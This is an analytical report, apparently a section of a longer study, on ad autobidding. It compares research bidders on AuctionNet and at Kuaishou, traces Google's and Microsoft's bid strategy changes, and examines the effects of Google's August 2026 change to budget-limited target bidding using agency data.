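The score penalizes a bidder for exceeding its target, but the extra sales can outweigh the penalty. On the smooth cost curve with k = 1.6, a bidder that raised its cost per sale from $10 to $12 would increase its sales from 100 to about 136, and its score would fall to 94. With k = 1.2, the same change would increase sales to about 249 and the score to 173. The break-even point is k = 1.5. Below that, a bidder that maximizes the score will exceed its target if it has enough budget, which an advertiser who means the target as a ceiling would consider a failure.

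In published tests, some bidders have exceeded their cost targets. Cai and colleagues at Alibaba reported in September 2026 that their bidder won 405 conversions at the standard budget but scored 367 after the penalty. If every campaign had exceeded its target by the same proportion, the average cost per conversion would have been 5% over target. If only campaigns with a quarter of the conversions had exceeded their targets, those campaigns would have been more than 25% over. A plain Decision Transformer lost a similar share to the penalty, falling from 364 to 329.

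Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The table gives results at the standard budget on the fuller version of AuctionNet, where conversions are plentiful. BCQ, CQL and IQL are offline reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Wu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PID controller | 240 | not tested |
| Model-predictive control | 262 | not tested |
| BCQ | 269 | 321 |
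| CQL | 296 | 171 |
| IQL | 306 | 281 |
| Decision Transformer | 300 | 329 |
| The paper's own method | 338 | 367 |

CQL scores close to the best standard method in one column and near the bottom in the other, so the setup must matter at least as much as the method. Part of the difference may arise because Wu and colleagues run 30 trials per configuration and report the average of the best five, which favors erratic bidders. Each paper reports that its own method scores highest, and both report that scores drop sharply when conversions are rare. On the sparse version of AuctionNet, the top scores are 30.5 and 37.1.

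Yang and colleagues also report how often bidders broke their constraints. They trained on seven periods and tested on the next seven, replacing one advertiser's bidder while the other 47 kept their recorded bids. Their method averaged 33.9 points on a different scale, against 31.4 for the best competing method and 30.8 for a Decision Transformer. They then ran two tests in which the rival advertisers could respond, one with 10% more budget for the rivals and the other with a 20% lower target.

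| Bidder | Score lost when rivals had 10% more budget | Score lost when the target fell 20% | Violation rate, normal conditions | Violation rate, changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast and solve (Naver) | 7.2% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Feedback control | 9.0% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| Decision Transformer | 22.6% | 13.9% | 10.8% | 28.7% |

The Decision Transformer had learned from records of the old market and kept bidding accordingly. The other two methods recalculate from current results, and the one with an explicit check on the target held up best. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method and covers one simulated market. Still, it suggests that a bidder that accounts for its limit only as part of its reward is the most likely to break that limit when conditions change.

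### Live campaigns

The most detailed live figures come from Wu and colleagues, whose system at Kuaishou works on three time scales. Every hour, a language model (GPT-4o) sets limits such as the highest and lowest permitted bid. Every two minutes, a learning program chooses among several bidders, including a PID controller, model-predictive control and a Decision Transformer, and the chosen bidder then bids in each auction. The hourly limits can allow bids of up to three times the target, so the average cost can exceed the target even when every bid is within the limits, although Wu and colleagues claim that such limits guarantee that the campaign meets its constraints.

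A one-week test in December 2025 ran the system on 4,982 campaigns and compared it with the platform's existing bidder, a Decision Transformer with manually written rules. The main measure was the share of campaigns, weighted by spending, whose actual CPA was within the target.

| Measure | Existing bidder | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in campaigns within target | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |
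| Conversion value | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
| Conversion value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |

With the existing bidder, a tenth of the money went to campaigns that missed their targets. The paper does not report by how much. Its other figures are not fully consistent. A conversion value of $20.0 million at $2.22 per dollar spent implies spending of about $9.0 million, but the stated budget for this stage was $8.7 million. That budget also averages about $250 a day per campaign, while elsewhere the paper gives daily budgets of $5,000 to $50,000.

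Even if the 90% is right, it is probably a poor measure of how well the software enforces a target that binds. A constrained maximizer is designed to end exactly on its target, so chance should put it slightly over in nearly half of all periods, however many sales it makes. If nine-tenths of spending was in campaigns within target, many of them probably had slack targets, or the platform allowed a margin. Slack is plausible because 94% to 98% of the budget was spent, so the budget was probably the binding constraint for most campaigns. Budget-limited campaigns often beat their targets even when the software does nothing to enforce them, as many did on Google until the company changed its bidding in August 2026.

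The system also did worse than the existing one in campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, where it falls back on a cautious Decision Transformer. Wu and colleagues report that these were 2.8% of the campaigns. The shop with 30 sales a month averages one a day, so it would be in this group.

There seems to be no sound public figure for how often campaigns on Google or Meta miss their cost targets, or by how much. Counting the misses would also require knowing which target applied. On Google, an advertiser can raise the target for phones by 40%, for example from $10 to $14, and can change the target partway through a month. Google therefore reports an "average target CPA", weighted by traffic, and advises advertisers to compare their actual CPA with it. A campaign with a CPA of $12 may have missed the $10 target the advertiser entered but still have met this average.

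## Platform documents on default strategies and looser targets

Google asks for a budget whenever an advertiser creates a campaign, but for most of the past five years the cost target in a Search campaign has been optional. If the advertiser leaves it out, the autobidder maximizes volume without enforcing a cost target.

### The merger of 2021 and the split of 2026

Until 2021, Google offered four separate strategies to advertisers who wanted conversions: Maximize conversions, Maximize conversion value, Target CPA and Target ROAS. Thavornvanit (2021), in *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized*, wrote for Google that advertisers had trouble choosing among them. Google therefore made Target CPA an optional setting in Maximize conversions, and Target ROAS an optional setting in Maximize conversion value.

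Thavornvanit's *Updates to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* (2021) followed in July with a timetable. Within weeks, advertisers could no longer choose the old strategies for single campaigns. Google planned to convert existing campaigns from July 2022 and portfolio strategies in 2023. It promised that bidding would stay the same, so Maximize conversions with a $10 target would bid exactly as Target CPA had at the same target.

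The merger did change how an advertiser set a cost limit. Previously, she chose a strategy that had a target. After the merger, she chose Maximize conversions whether or not she wanted a limit, and leaving the target field empty meant no limit. On the price list with fifty conversions, an advertiser with an ample budget would buy ten more conversions, at $20 each, if she left the field empty instead of entering $10.

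In June 2026, Google again gave its target-based strategies separate names. *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns* calls this "purely a visual change". "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA" becomes "Target CPA", and the ROAS version changes in the same way. The new names appear first in the web interface and later in Google's other tools, so one strategy may have two names for a while. In a post for developers, Google (2026) said it wanted to distinguish more clearly between volume-focused and target-focused goals. It had also given clarity as its reason for merging the names earlier.

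According to the developer post, the bidding logic stays exactly as it was, but one sentence in the post is hard to reconcile with this. It says that campaigns with a target will focus on the target instead of "maximizing volume by internally lowering bids when budgets become constrained". A constrained maximizer lowers its bids in this way when its budget binds. The sentence probably refers to a separate change to budget-limited campaigns that Google began to roll out later, on 17 August. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, at one point gives it the opposite meaning, that Target CPA lowers its bids when the budget runs short.

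### What a new campaign starts with

Google's *Set up Smart Bidding* tells an advertiser setting up a Search campaign to enter a daily budget, then choose "Conversions" or "Conversion value". Google adds that people with more bidding experience can select a strategy directly. Google's *Create a Performance Max campaign with no guidance* describes the same choice, after which the advertiser can tick a box to set a target cost per action or a target return. If she leaves the box unticked, the campaign has no cost limit.

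Google's guide for beginners, *Create a campaign that reaches new customers*, also starts with volume, suggesting Maximize conversions to advertisers who want sales or leads. It says they don't need a maximum bid because the budget controls how much they spend, though not what each sale costs.

Other advice from Google favors targets. In *Budgets, bidding & AI-powered campaigns*, a March 2026 podcast, Google product manager Carlo Buchmann says advertisers can generally start with the strategy they eventually want, even without past data. The host, Ginny Marvin, recommends using a target as often as possible so that Google knows what the business needs. Google's *Optimize your Video campaign for more conversions* advises starting with Target CPA if the advertiser has a cost in mind. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, a later episode advised starting new campaigns aimed at conversions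 with Maximize conversions or Maximize conversion value. The episode was comparing these with Maximize clicks, so this was not necessarily advice against targets.

Most of this advice is consistent if Google recommends a target to advertisers who know what a sale should cost and maximizing volume to those who don't. Google also directs advertisers with a specific return in mind to Target CPA instead of Maximize conversions. New advertisers are the least likely to know the right figure, so many probably start without a target.

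Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* also requires Search and Shopping advertisers to have at least 15 conversions in the past 30 days before using the strategy. For Target CPA, Search Engine Land suggests waiting until a Maximize conversions campaign gets 30 conversions in 30 days. An advertiser who follows either guideline sets her target after seeing what a campaign without one achieved.

The results of that campaign can determine the limit. When an advertiser creates a Target ROAS strategy, Google recommends a figure based on her actual ROAS over the last few weeks, leaving out the most recent days because some sales arrive late. Suppose a shop sells an item for $40 and keeps $16 of it before advertising. On the smooth cost curve with k = 1.6, a volume-maximizing campaign with a budget of $2,453 gets 175 sales at $14 each, for a ROAS of 286% and a profit of $350. Google's recommendation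 would be close to 286%. At 400%, the most profitable target, the shop would make $600 and spend less than half as much. Google also tells advertisers to consider their business goals, and they can enter a different number, but a shop that accepts the recommendation sets its target at the level of its past overspending.

Microsoft's search advertising business adopted Google's 2021 model in 2025. According to PPC Land, new Microsoft campaigns could no longer use Target CPA or Target ROAS as separate strategies from 4 August. Both became optional goals within Maximize conversions and Maximize conversion value, and Microsoft too cited confusion among advertisers. Existing campaigns kept running as before. Google reversed its model less than a year later, so Google advertisers now choose between volume and a target, while Microsoft advertisers choose a volume strategy and may add a target.

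Meta also lists the two separately, as Highest Volume and Cost Per Result Goal. Among smaller platforms, Taboola's developer guide, *Bidding strategies*, recommends maximizing conversions for new campaigns.

### Smart Bidding Exploration

Advertisers who have a target can also agree to loosen it. Google introduced Smart Bidding Exploration in 2025 for Search campaigns with a target ROAS, according to Search Engine Journal. The advertiser ticks a box to accept a lower return in exchange for sales from searches that her campaign would normally bid too little to win. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, she can choose a tolerance between 5% and 30%. In Google's example, a 200% target with a 10% tolerance becomes an effective target of 180%. The bid strategy report shows the effective target.

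An advertiser could also set the target to 180% herself. According to Google, a lower target generally raises bids on all searches alike, while Exploration raises them on particular kinds of search. Google gives the example of a mortgage lender that already bids successfully on queries such as "mortgage" and "home loan", which Google's models predict will convert. The lender may be missing customers who search in less common ways.

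Exploration would not help the bidder in the formal model. If predictions are accurate and auctions truthful, that bidder does best with one multiplier for every auction, and bidding extra on some queries cannot gain conversions and may lose some. Exploration can beat a uniformly lower target only if Google's predictions for unusual queries are wrong or very uncertain. The extra spending then buys information as well as sales. Google keeps using what it has learned after the advertiser turns the feature off, so part of the extra spending resembles an investment.

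Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* reports that campaigns using Exploration see, on average, 19% more conversions and 18% more distinct search categories that produce conversions, based on internal data from 11 March to 11 April 2025. PPC Land also reports a Google claim of 27% more unique converting users on Search. None of these figures comes with the change in spending, which an advertiser would need to judge whether the extra conversions were worth buying.

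A uniformly lower target would also increase conversions. The next table shows what would happen if the shop with the $40 item lowered its target from the most profitable level by the amounts Google permits. The return on added spend is the revenue from the additional sales divided by the added ad spend.

| Reduction | Target ROAS | Sales | Ad spend | Return on added spend | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
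| None | 400% | 100 | $1,000 | – | $600 |
| 5% | 380% | 109 | $1,147 | 244% | $596 |
| 10% | 360% | 119 | $1,324 | 237% | $583 |
| 30% | 280% | 181 | $2,589 | 204% | $311 |

Lowering the target by 10% raises sales by 19%, the same as Google's average for Exploration, and raises spending by 32%. The match is partly coincidence, because the curve is only an example and Google does not give the average tolerance behind its figure. But a 19% gain does not show that Exploration finds sales that a lower target would miss. The shop needs a return of 250% to break even, so the added sales lose money in every row.

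Kristina Park, another Google product manager, gave a better comparison in the March podcast. She said that advertisers who enable Exploration see 10% more conversions on average than if they had simply lowered their ROAS target. If that held for the shop at an effective target of 360%, it would get 131 sales for $1,457 and make a profit of $641, which is more than it would make by leaving the target alone. That result depends on Park's 10% figure, for which she gave neither data nor method.

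An advertiser can test the feature on her own campaign. Google recommends running the experiment for at least six weeks and gathering at least 50 conversions before judging the result. With 50 conversions, chance alone typically moves the count by 14%, which is more than the effect of a 10% tolerance on the return. Google suggests measuring success by traffic diversity, the variety of searches that the campaign reaches, but this can rise while profit falls.

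Exploration works only when the budget is not the binding constraint, which follows from the rule of the smaller multiplier. Google turns it off if the budget becomes tight and describes it as intended for advertisers with uncapped budgets. Google advises against bid limits and tells advertisers who have them to remove them about two weeks before turning Exploration on. It also advises against raising the base target to offset the tolerance. A shop that wanted to keep its 400% return could set a 444% target and accept a 10% tolerance, but Google warns that this would leave the software fewer new searches to try. An advertiser who follows all this advice is limited only by a looser return target.

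In June 2026, Google extended Exploration to all Performance Max campaigns without a product feed, the list of items a retailer uploads for Shopping ads. It also opened a test version for Shopping campaigns and Performance Max campaigns with a feed. The gains Google quoted in the announcement came from data collected more than a year before the expansion.

### Promotion mode

Promotion mode loosens a target for a fixed period. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Promotion Mode, Campaign Total Budgets & More* (2025) reported early tests in September 2025, and Google opened a beta for Search and Performance Max in June 2026. The advertiser picks a window of 3 to 14 days, sets a ROAS tolerance and can add to her daily budget. Both settings return to normal when the window closes. According to Smarter Ecommerce's *Google's Promotion Mode is live (Beta)* (2026), a post by an advertising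 software vendor, she can change the tolerance during the window but not the underlying target.

Retailers could already use a seasonality adjustment, which changes the predicted conversion rate for a few days. The shoe shop with a $20 target CPA values a click with a 4% chance of a sale at $0.80, before the autobidder applies its multiplier. If the shop expects a sale weekend to raise that chance to 6%, a seasonality adjustment raises the value to $1.20. The average cost per sale stays at $20 if the forecast is right. Promotion mode can also raise the bid, but it does so by loosening the target. With $80 orders, a $20 target CPA is a ROAS of 400%. A 20% tolerance lowers that to 320%, or $25 per sale, so the click is worth $1.00 even if the chance of a sale stays at 4%.

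Promotion mode combines extra budget with a tolerance because either one alone may have no effect. If the shop in the table has a budget of exactly $1,000, it needs both the 360% target and another $324 of budget to get 119 sales.

Google's announcement gives no figure for how much promotion mode increases sales. The mode's clearest advantage over changing the settings by hand is that it restores the original limits automatically, so a target loosened for a sale doesn't stay loose because the advertiser forgot to reset it.

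### Cost targets or volume

Until the middle of 2026, platforms seemed to be moving advertisers from cost targets to volume. Google made targets optional in 2021, and Microsoft did the same in 2025. In October 2025, Google also added bidding without targets for App campaigns through its developer interface. Google's beginner guide and Taboola's documentation both suggest maximizing conversions for new campaigns. Exploration and promotion mode also trade return for volume, but only with the advertiser's permission.

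The 2026 renaming does not fit this account, because it made targets more visible on the largest search platform. Marvin's advice to use a target whenever possible does not fit it either. Google also built Exploration, one of its main tools for growth, around advertisers who have a return goal, since it requires a target ROAS and is unavailable with Maximize conversion value.

Google recommends that campaigns with targets have budgets high enough never to limit spending, according to Search Engine Journal. For Maximize conversions, where the budget is the only limit, it expects the campaign to spend the whole budget. In both cases, only one limit restricts spending. This suggests that Google is not simply steering advertisers away from cost targets, since it also discourages those who have a target from letting the budget limit their spending.

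Removing a budget can raise spending as much as removing a target. On the price list, an advertiser who keeps a $10 target but removes a $120 budget, as Google recommends, gets 40 conversions for $400 instead of 20 for $120, and Google's revenue from her more than triples.

The advertiser may also gain. If a conversion is worth $18 to her, her profit rises from $240 to $320, so the small budget had been limiting her profit. If a conversion is worth only $10 and she set her target at that value, her profit falls from $80 to nothing. In that case, the small budget had protected her from a badly chosen target. Google's advice is good for advertisers who have worked out their targets carefully, but it removes a safeguard for those who entered a rough estimate.

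None of these documents shows how many advertisers keep a default. Google said in 2021 that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding, but that figure includes strategies both with and without targets. If nearly everyone who wanted a cost limit filled in the optional field, the merger changed little except the menu. If many left the field empty because they didn't notice it or had no figure in mind, the merger may have removed cost limits from many new campaigns without changing how the software bids. Comparing the number of new campaigns with a target before and after each change would help distinguish these possibilities, though other changes in the market would also affect that number.

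## Before-and-after data: Google's August 2026 change to target bidding

Google merged its bid strategies in 2021 and renamed them in 2026, which changed the options advertisers saw but not the bids. On 17 August 2026, it began changing bids for campaigns that have a cost target and a budget too small to reach it.

Before the change, campaigns that Google labels "Limited by budget" often beat their targets. According to a Google sales deck slide described by PPC Land, the software lowered its bids when the budget was short to make the money last, and low bids win cheap conversions. The formal model predicts the same result for a campaign whose target is slack.

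Under the new rule, results move toward the target whatever the budget. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that has recently paid $5 per conversion. If the advertiser does nothing, its cost moves closer to $10. Similarly, a campaign with a 200% return target that has been returning 400% moves down toward 200%. The budget stays the same, so if the cost per conversion doubles, the advertiser gets half as many conversions for the same money.

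### Which campaigns changed

The new rule covers Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Travel and Demand Gen campaigns (Demand Gen places ads on YouTube, Gmail and elsewhere). Display and Hotel campaigns already followed it. App campaigns and two types of video campaign keep the old rule. Google announced the change in June. *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's note that the worldwide rollout took ten days.

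The change affects only campaigns that have a target, are limited by their budget, and are beating the target. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, gave these conditions in a podcast interview shortly before the change began, as PPC Land's *Google puts ad group targets in scope* (2026) reports. Targets that an advertiser sets for an ad group, a subdivision of a campaign, also count.

Google did not change advertisers' targets or budgets. From 6 July it offered a Bid Target Adjustment Tool, which showed advertisers their campaigns' recent performance and let them adopt it as the new target. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, the tool recommends no target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions because their results are too unpredictable, so advertisers had to work out new targets for those campaigns themselves.

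### Twelve conversions instead of twenty

In the price list with fifty conversions, an advertiser with a $10 target and a $120 budget gets the 20 cheapest conversions under the old rule, ten at $4 and ten at $8, at an average of $6. If the average has to be $10, the same $120 buys 12 conversions.

A bidder can reach that result by bidding as if its budget were ample and entering only some of the auctions. With a $10 target and plenty of money, it bids about $18 per expected conversion and wins 40 conversions for $400. A budget of $120 is 30% of that. If the bidder enters a random 30% of the auctions, or enters all of them until the money runs out, it wins about three conversions at each of $4, $8, $12 and $16, for a total of 12 conversions for $120.

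This is an illustration, because Google has not published how it now allocates a limited budget. It says only that costs will move closer to the target, so the cost for a real campaign in this position might settle at $8 or $9.

Ryan and Scharmüller, in *Google's Smart Bidding Change*, a July podcast from their company Smarter Ecommerce, pointed out that the software can lower a fixed-budget campaign's return only by buying clicks that are less likely to lead to sales or by paying more per click. Either way, expensive conversions replace cheap ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads' Target-Based Bidding Update For Ecommerce* tells retailers that the system will pursue "additional conversions that cost more", but a campaign that was already spending its whole budget ends up with fewer conversions.

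### Five choices

Google listed five options for advertisers. The table applies each one to the price list, using the illustrative rationing rule. The last column assumes a sale is worth $18 to the advertiser before ad costs.

| Choice | Conversions | Spend | Average cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change: $10 target, $120 budget | 20 | $120 | $6 | $240 |
| Do nothing | 12 | $120 | $10 | $96 |
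| Set a custom target of $7 | about 17 | $120 | $7 | $189 |
| Match the target to recent results, $6 | 20 | $120 | $6 | $240 |
| Switch to Maximize conversions | 20 | $120 | $6 | $240 |
| Keep the $10 target and raise the budget to $400 | 40 | $400 | $10 | $320 |

Raising the budget is the most profitable choice, but it was already available. The old rule would also have bought 40 conversions for $400.

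Matching the target and switching strategy both restore the old result, but only while prices stay the same. If every price on the list rises by a quarter, a campaign with a $6 target buys about 12 conversions for $75 and leaves $45 of its $120 budget unspent. Under the old rule, the same budget with a $10 target would have bought 17 conversions at about $7 each. Google also tells advertisers who match their targets that they can raise their budgets later, but on the original price list, a campaign with a $6 target could not spend the extra money.

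Maximize conversions has the opposite weakness of overpaying when prices rise. If prices tripled, it would spend the $120 on ten conversions at $12 each, more than the advertiser was willing to pay, while a campaign with a $10 ceiling would buy nothing. Google warns that costs under Maximize conversions will vary as the budget changes.

Before August, an advertiser could ask for as many conversions as $120 would buy at an average cost of no more than $10 each. In the campaigns covered by the change, neither replacement lets her set both limits in the old form. She may still be able to set both by using one total budget for a campaign with fixed dates. Google says that these campaigns behave as before and use as much of the budget as possible "unless the campaign is target constrained".

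### From ceiling to goal

Treating the target as a ceiling rather than a goal changes bids only when the budget is short. With a $120 budget and a $10 target, a bidder that maximizes conversions under the ceiling would buy 20 at $6 each if they were available, while a bidder that aims for an average of $10 would buy 12.

In the formal model, the change replaces the inequality in the cost constraint with an equals sign:

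Σ pⱼxⱼ = T × Σ vⱼxⱼ

If the campaign also spends its whole budget, the number of conversions has to be B/T, or $120 / $10 = 12, so the software has nothing left to maximize. Marvin's wording fits this reading. Search Engine Journal quotes her as saying that the system tries to find as many conversions as possible "at the ROAS/CPA target you set". The wording for a ceiling would be "at or below".

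The test from the formal analysis, which adds ten $2 conversions to the market, leads to the same conclusion. Under the old rule, the $120 budget would buy 27 conversions instead of 20. Under the illustrative new rule, it would still buy 12, because a bidder with ample money would still average $10 per conversion. The budget-limited bidder would gain nothing. A satisficer might not gain either, but it would have no reason to turn down a cheaper result.

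When a campaign has a limited budget, the software now aims to hit the target instead of treating it as a limit. Suppose a shop owner set a target of $10 per sale because that was the most she could pay and still keep a decent margin. The software would now try to get her sales at $10 each, the worst result she would accept.

### Google's case

Google's main argument, made in a July email quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Changes With Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget*, is that with the old behavior "it's hard to know exactly what performance to expect" after a budget increase. A campaign that had been beating its target drifted toward it as the budget grew, as the price list shows. Marvin said this confused and frustrated advertisers.

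| Budget | Old rule | New rule (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 | 20 conversions at $6 | 12 conversions at $10 |
| $240 | 30 conversions at $8 | 24 conversions at $10 |
| $400 | 40 conversions at $10 | 40 conversions at $10 |

The new rule is more predictable because the average cost per conversion stays at $10 whatever the budget, but advertisers get fewer conversions at every budget below $400. Adding $120 to the original budget used to bring ten more conversions at $12 each. It now brings twelve at $10 each, which looks like a better deal only because the advertiser starts with fewer conversions.

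Google may have had a fault to fix, however. Aaron Levy, a practitioner quoted in Search Engine Journal, described a campaign with a target of $12 per conversion and an actual cost of $8. If the advertiser doubled the budget, he said, the cost might jump to $16. The campaign would then be well over its target, and the second half of the money would have brought in no conversions. A correct version of the old rule would never do this. If Google's software did, advertisers had good reason to complain, but enforcing the target as a ceiling would also have solved the problem.

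The second argument is consistency. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Making Broader Smart Bidding Updates?* (2026), Marvin told a critic that campaigns with enough budget already bid this way, so a target will now mean the same thing in every campaign. This is true in the illustration, since the bidder offers $18 per expected conversion with or without a budget limit. But when the budget is short, every $16 conversion uses up money that could have bought two at $8.

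Google's slide also claims that such a campaign can "appear to overachieve" while "missing high quality demand", because lower bids kept it out of some auctions for people who were likely to buy. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce defended this reasoning, arguing that the old software relied too heavily on the safest opportunities and explored too little. As with Smart Bidding Exploration, trying more auctions helps only if Google's predictions are poor or if the customers found there are worth more than the recorded sale. Otherwise, the more expensive conversions are worth no more to the advertiser than the cheaper ones.

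Google also denies that the change is a way to make advertisers spend more, writing in its FAQ that the change "will not directly result in increased spend" and that budgets still apply. This is correct for the affected advertiser, because she was already spending her whole budget.

### The critics' case

Kirk Williams, who runs an advertising agency, asked why Google would build a system that would "choose to be dumber when limited by budget". Another practitioner, Maggie Humphrey, suspected that Google was giving up efficiency to spend more and calling the result predictability. Several critics had used the old behavior on purpose, including one quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Ending Target Overperformance* (2026) who ran his best accounts with loose targets.

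Ryan agreed with much of Google's reasoning but objected to how the company marketed the change. He and Scharmüller called it a carrot and a stick, with smoother growth for advertisers who raise their budgets and worse results for those who don't. They had seen Google slides in which the budget rises fivefold and the return stays exactly the same. Ryan did not find this credible because returns diminish as budgets rise. Julie Friedman Bacchini, another practitioner, complained that every section of Google's documentation ended with an instruction to increase budgets.

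Ryan also described a client that judges its ads by its own sales records rather than Google's figures. Google reported a return well above the target, but by the client's records the ads only broke even. The target was lower than the client needed, and it had worked only because the budget kept the return from falling that low. If the campaign's return now falls to that target, the client loses money. A higher target would prevent this, but the client has to find the right one again by trial.

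The critics also noticed that the change does not lower costs for advertisers who are paying more than their target. Greg Finn, the host of the August podcast, asked Marvin whether it would bring down the cost of a campaign with a $100 target that was paying $125 per conversion. "Yeah. No, it won't," she answered, explaining that the system already tries to reach the target in such cases. A week earlier, one practitioner had welcomed the change, believing that it would also lower costs that were above target.

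In *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, Rijo (2026) calls this asymmetry the part that matters. Marvin's answer makes sense if the old software was already doing all it could for campaigns over target. The new rule aims at the target from either side, but introducing it changes only the campaigns that were cheaper than their targets, which become more expensive.

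Rijo also quotes a marketing director at a gambling company who wrote that "budget is the new quality score", meaning that Google now rewards money where it once rewarded relevant ads. This is not quite right on the price list, because an advertiser with a large budget gets no reward and pays the same $10 as before. The advertiser with a small budget loses the discount it used to get from buying only the cheapest conversions.

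### Smarter Ecommerce's data

Before the change, Smarter Ecommerce examined thousands of campaigns with ROAS targets. Results were volatile among campaigns with few monthly conversions, with some above target, some below and some on it. As conversions increased, the share of campaigns missing their targets fell toward zero, but the share beating them stayed at roughly 20% to 25%. Chance alone cannot explain why that share held steady, because the effect of chance shrinks as conversions increase. Slack targets can explain it, although the company did not say how many of these campaigns were limited by budget.

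In October smec published the first results to cover more than a few weeks. The median budget-limited campaign had been beating its ROAS target by about 20%, but within three weeks of the change it was roughly on target (Rijo, 2026, *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*). Ryan and Scharmüller concluded that Google's diagnosis had been right and that the software did what Google promised, but much faster than the gradual adjustment they had expected. In August, Ryan had advised advertisers to wait 30 to 60 days before judging the change.

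If spending stayed the same and the surplus disappeared entirely through lower performance, the median campaign lost about 17% of its revenue from ads (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83). But the surplus is the ratio of actual to target ROAS, so raising the target also removes it. Google had spent six weeks urging advertisers to raise their ROAS targets to match recent results, and those who did lost the surplus without losing sales. The campaigns in the group can also change, since one with a tighter target may spend less and lose the "Limited by budget" label. The 20% figure is therefore a better measure of how closely campaigns now follow their targets than of how much advertisers lost.

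Click prices are better evidence of real losses, because a higher target should make clicks cheaper. Smarter Ecommerce reported that one British homeware retailer's average cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. At that price, a fixed budget buys about 37% fewer clicks. This is only one retailer, and Rijo notes that all the figures come from Smarter Ecommerce's own analysis, with no response from Google.

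### Cheaper clicks for rivals

Click prices also changed in campaigns that the update was not supposed to affect. In September, Ryan published a chart of median click prices in campaigns with and without the budget limit, which *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced. The two medians diverged after 17 August, with prices rising for budget-limited campaigns. Ryan thinks these campaigns gave up many cheap clicks, which then became available to everyone else.

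The price list shows how this could happen. Under the old rule, the bidder with $120 wins all 20 of the conversions at $4 and $8. Under the illustrative new rule, it wins only six of those, plus a total of six at $12 and $16. Its rivals gain 14 cheap conversions and lose six expensive ones, for a net gain of eight.

If those rivals have $10 targets and ample budgets, eight more conversions let them spend up to $80 more and stay on target. Google still collects $120 from the first bidder but may collect more from the others. Google's statement that the change will not directly increase the advertiser's spending can be true even if total spending rises.

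Williams asked whether the data meant that Google had improved the system for everyone except the budget-limited accounts, and Schwartz agreed. Liquid welfare, the measure used in the equilibrium analysis, also registers an improvement. It caps each advertiser's value at its budget, so the first bidder counts for $120 whether it gets 20 conversions or 12. Its rivals' eight extra conversions add $80, so liquid welfare rises by $80 even though the first bidder has lost eight conversions.

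Smarter Ecommerce's hosts believe that some unaffected advertisers raised their ROAS targets anyway. That would also make clicks cheaper, both for those advertisers and for their competitors. The chart cannot separate this effect from that of budget-limited campaigns releasing cheap clicks.

The comparison between campaigns with and without a budget limit is also poorly controlled because both groups compete in the same auctions, as they do when a platform runs a test on half its advertisers. The change probably moves the campaigns without a budget limit in the opposite direction, so the gap between the two lines overstates how much more the budget-limited campaigns pay.

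### Amsive's first week

The marketing agency Amsive published the earliest detailed figures in *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026). It compared each advertiser's results for the week of 17 to 23 August with that advertiser's own average over the previous three weeks. The data covered dozens of advertisers, hundreds of campaigns and millions of dollars in spending. Amsive excluded accounts with major changes to their tracking or structure and checked that no single large account was driving the results.

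In Search campaigns, clicks cost 4% more, the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell by 15%, and the cost per conversion rose by 21%. Campaigns that Google labelled as limited by budget accounted for nearly four-fifths of the spending after the change. They paid more per click and got fewer clicks, as expected from the price list. Campaigns with room in their budgets got more clicks at lower prices, but a much smaller share of them converted, so their cost per conversion also rose.

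Search campaigns with a target CPA stayed close to their baseline. Campaigns with a target ROAS, a smaller group, got more clicks for less money, but their return fell by 32%. Amsive also gave figures by industry.

| Industry | Change in the first week |
| --- | --- |
| Financial services | CPA up about 30% |
| B2B technology | CPA up 28% to 34% |
| Healthcare | CPA up about 29% |
| Home services | CPA up about 22% |
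| Senior living | CPA up about 8% |
| Insurance | CPA up about 5% |
| Education | CPA close to the baseline |
| Retail, target ROAS only | ROAS down 29% to 35% |

It is probably too early to attribute most of these changes to Google's new rule. The rollout finished four days after the week ended, and Amsive had already adjusted some of its clients' targets. The larger problem is that conversions are reported late. Amsive published on 28 August, five days after the last click in its sample, and mentions no correction for unreported sales in its note on method. If 15% of sales were still missing, the conversion rate would look 15% lower even if nothing had changed, and that alone would raise the reported CPA by 18%, most of the 21% increase.

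Late conversions would also explain why the conversion rate fell in campaigns that were not limited by budget, even though Google says it did not change those campaigns. They cannot explain higher click prices, because Google knows the price of a click immediately. The increase in click prices for budget-limited campaigns is therefore Amsive's most reliable result, and it agrees with Smarter Ecommerce's results.

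The breakdown by strategy raises another doubt. If target CPA campaigns hardly changed, most of the 21% must have come from campaigns with other bid strategies, some of which may have had no target. Amsive calls its results observational and does not claim that the update caused every change.

The two companies found opposite shifts in why budget-limited ads fail to appear. Google reports the share of possible showings that a campaign loses because its budget has run out, and the share it loses because its Ad Rank is too low. Ryan found that budget-limited campaigns used to lose most of their showings to low rank, since the software had cut their bids, and that this was reversing. The illustrative rule predicts this reversal, because the bidder bids high and runs out of money instead. Amsive found a shift from budget to rank. Its data come from a single week during the rollout and cover Search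 ads from many industries, while Smarter Ecommerce's clients are retailers. It remains unclear which pattern is typical.

### Later prices and Google's revenue

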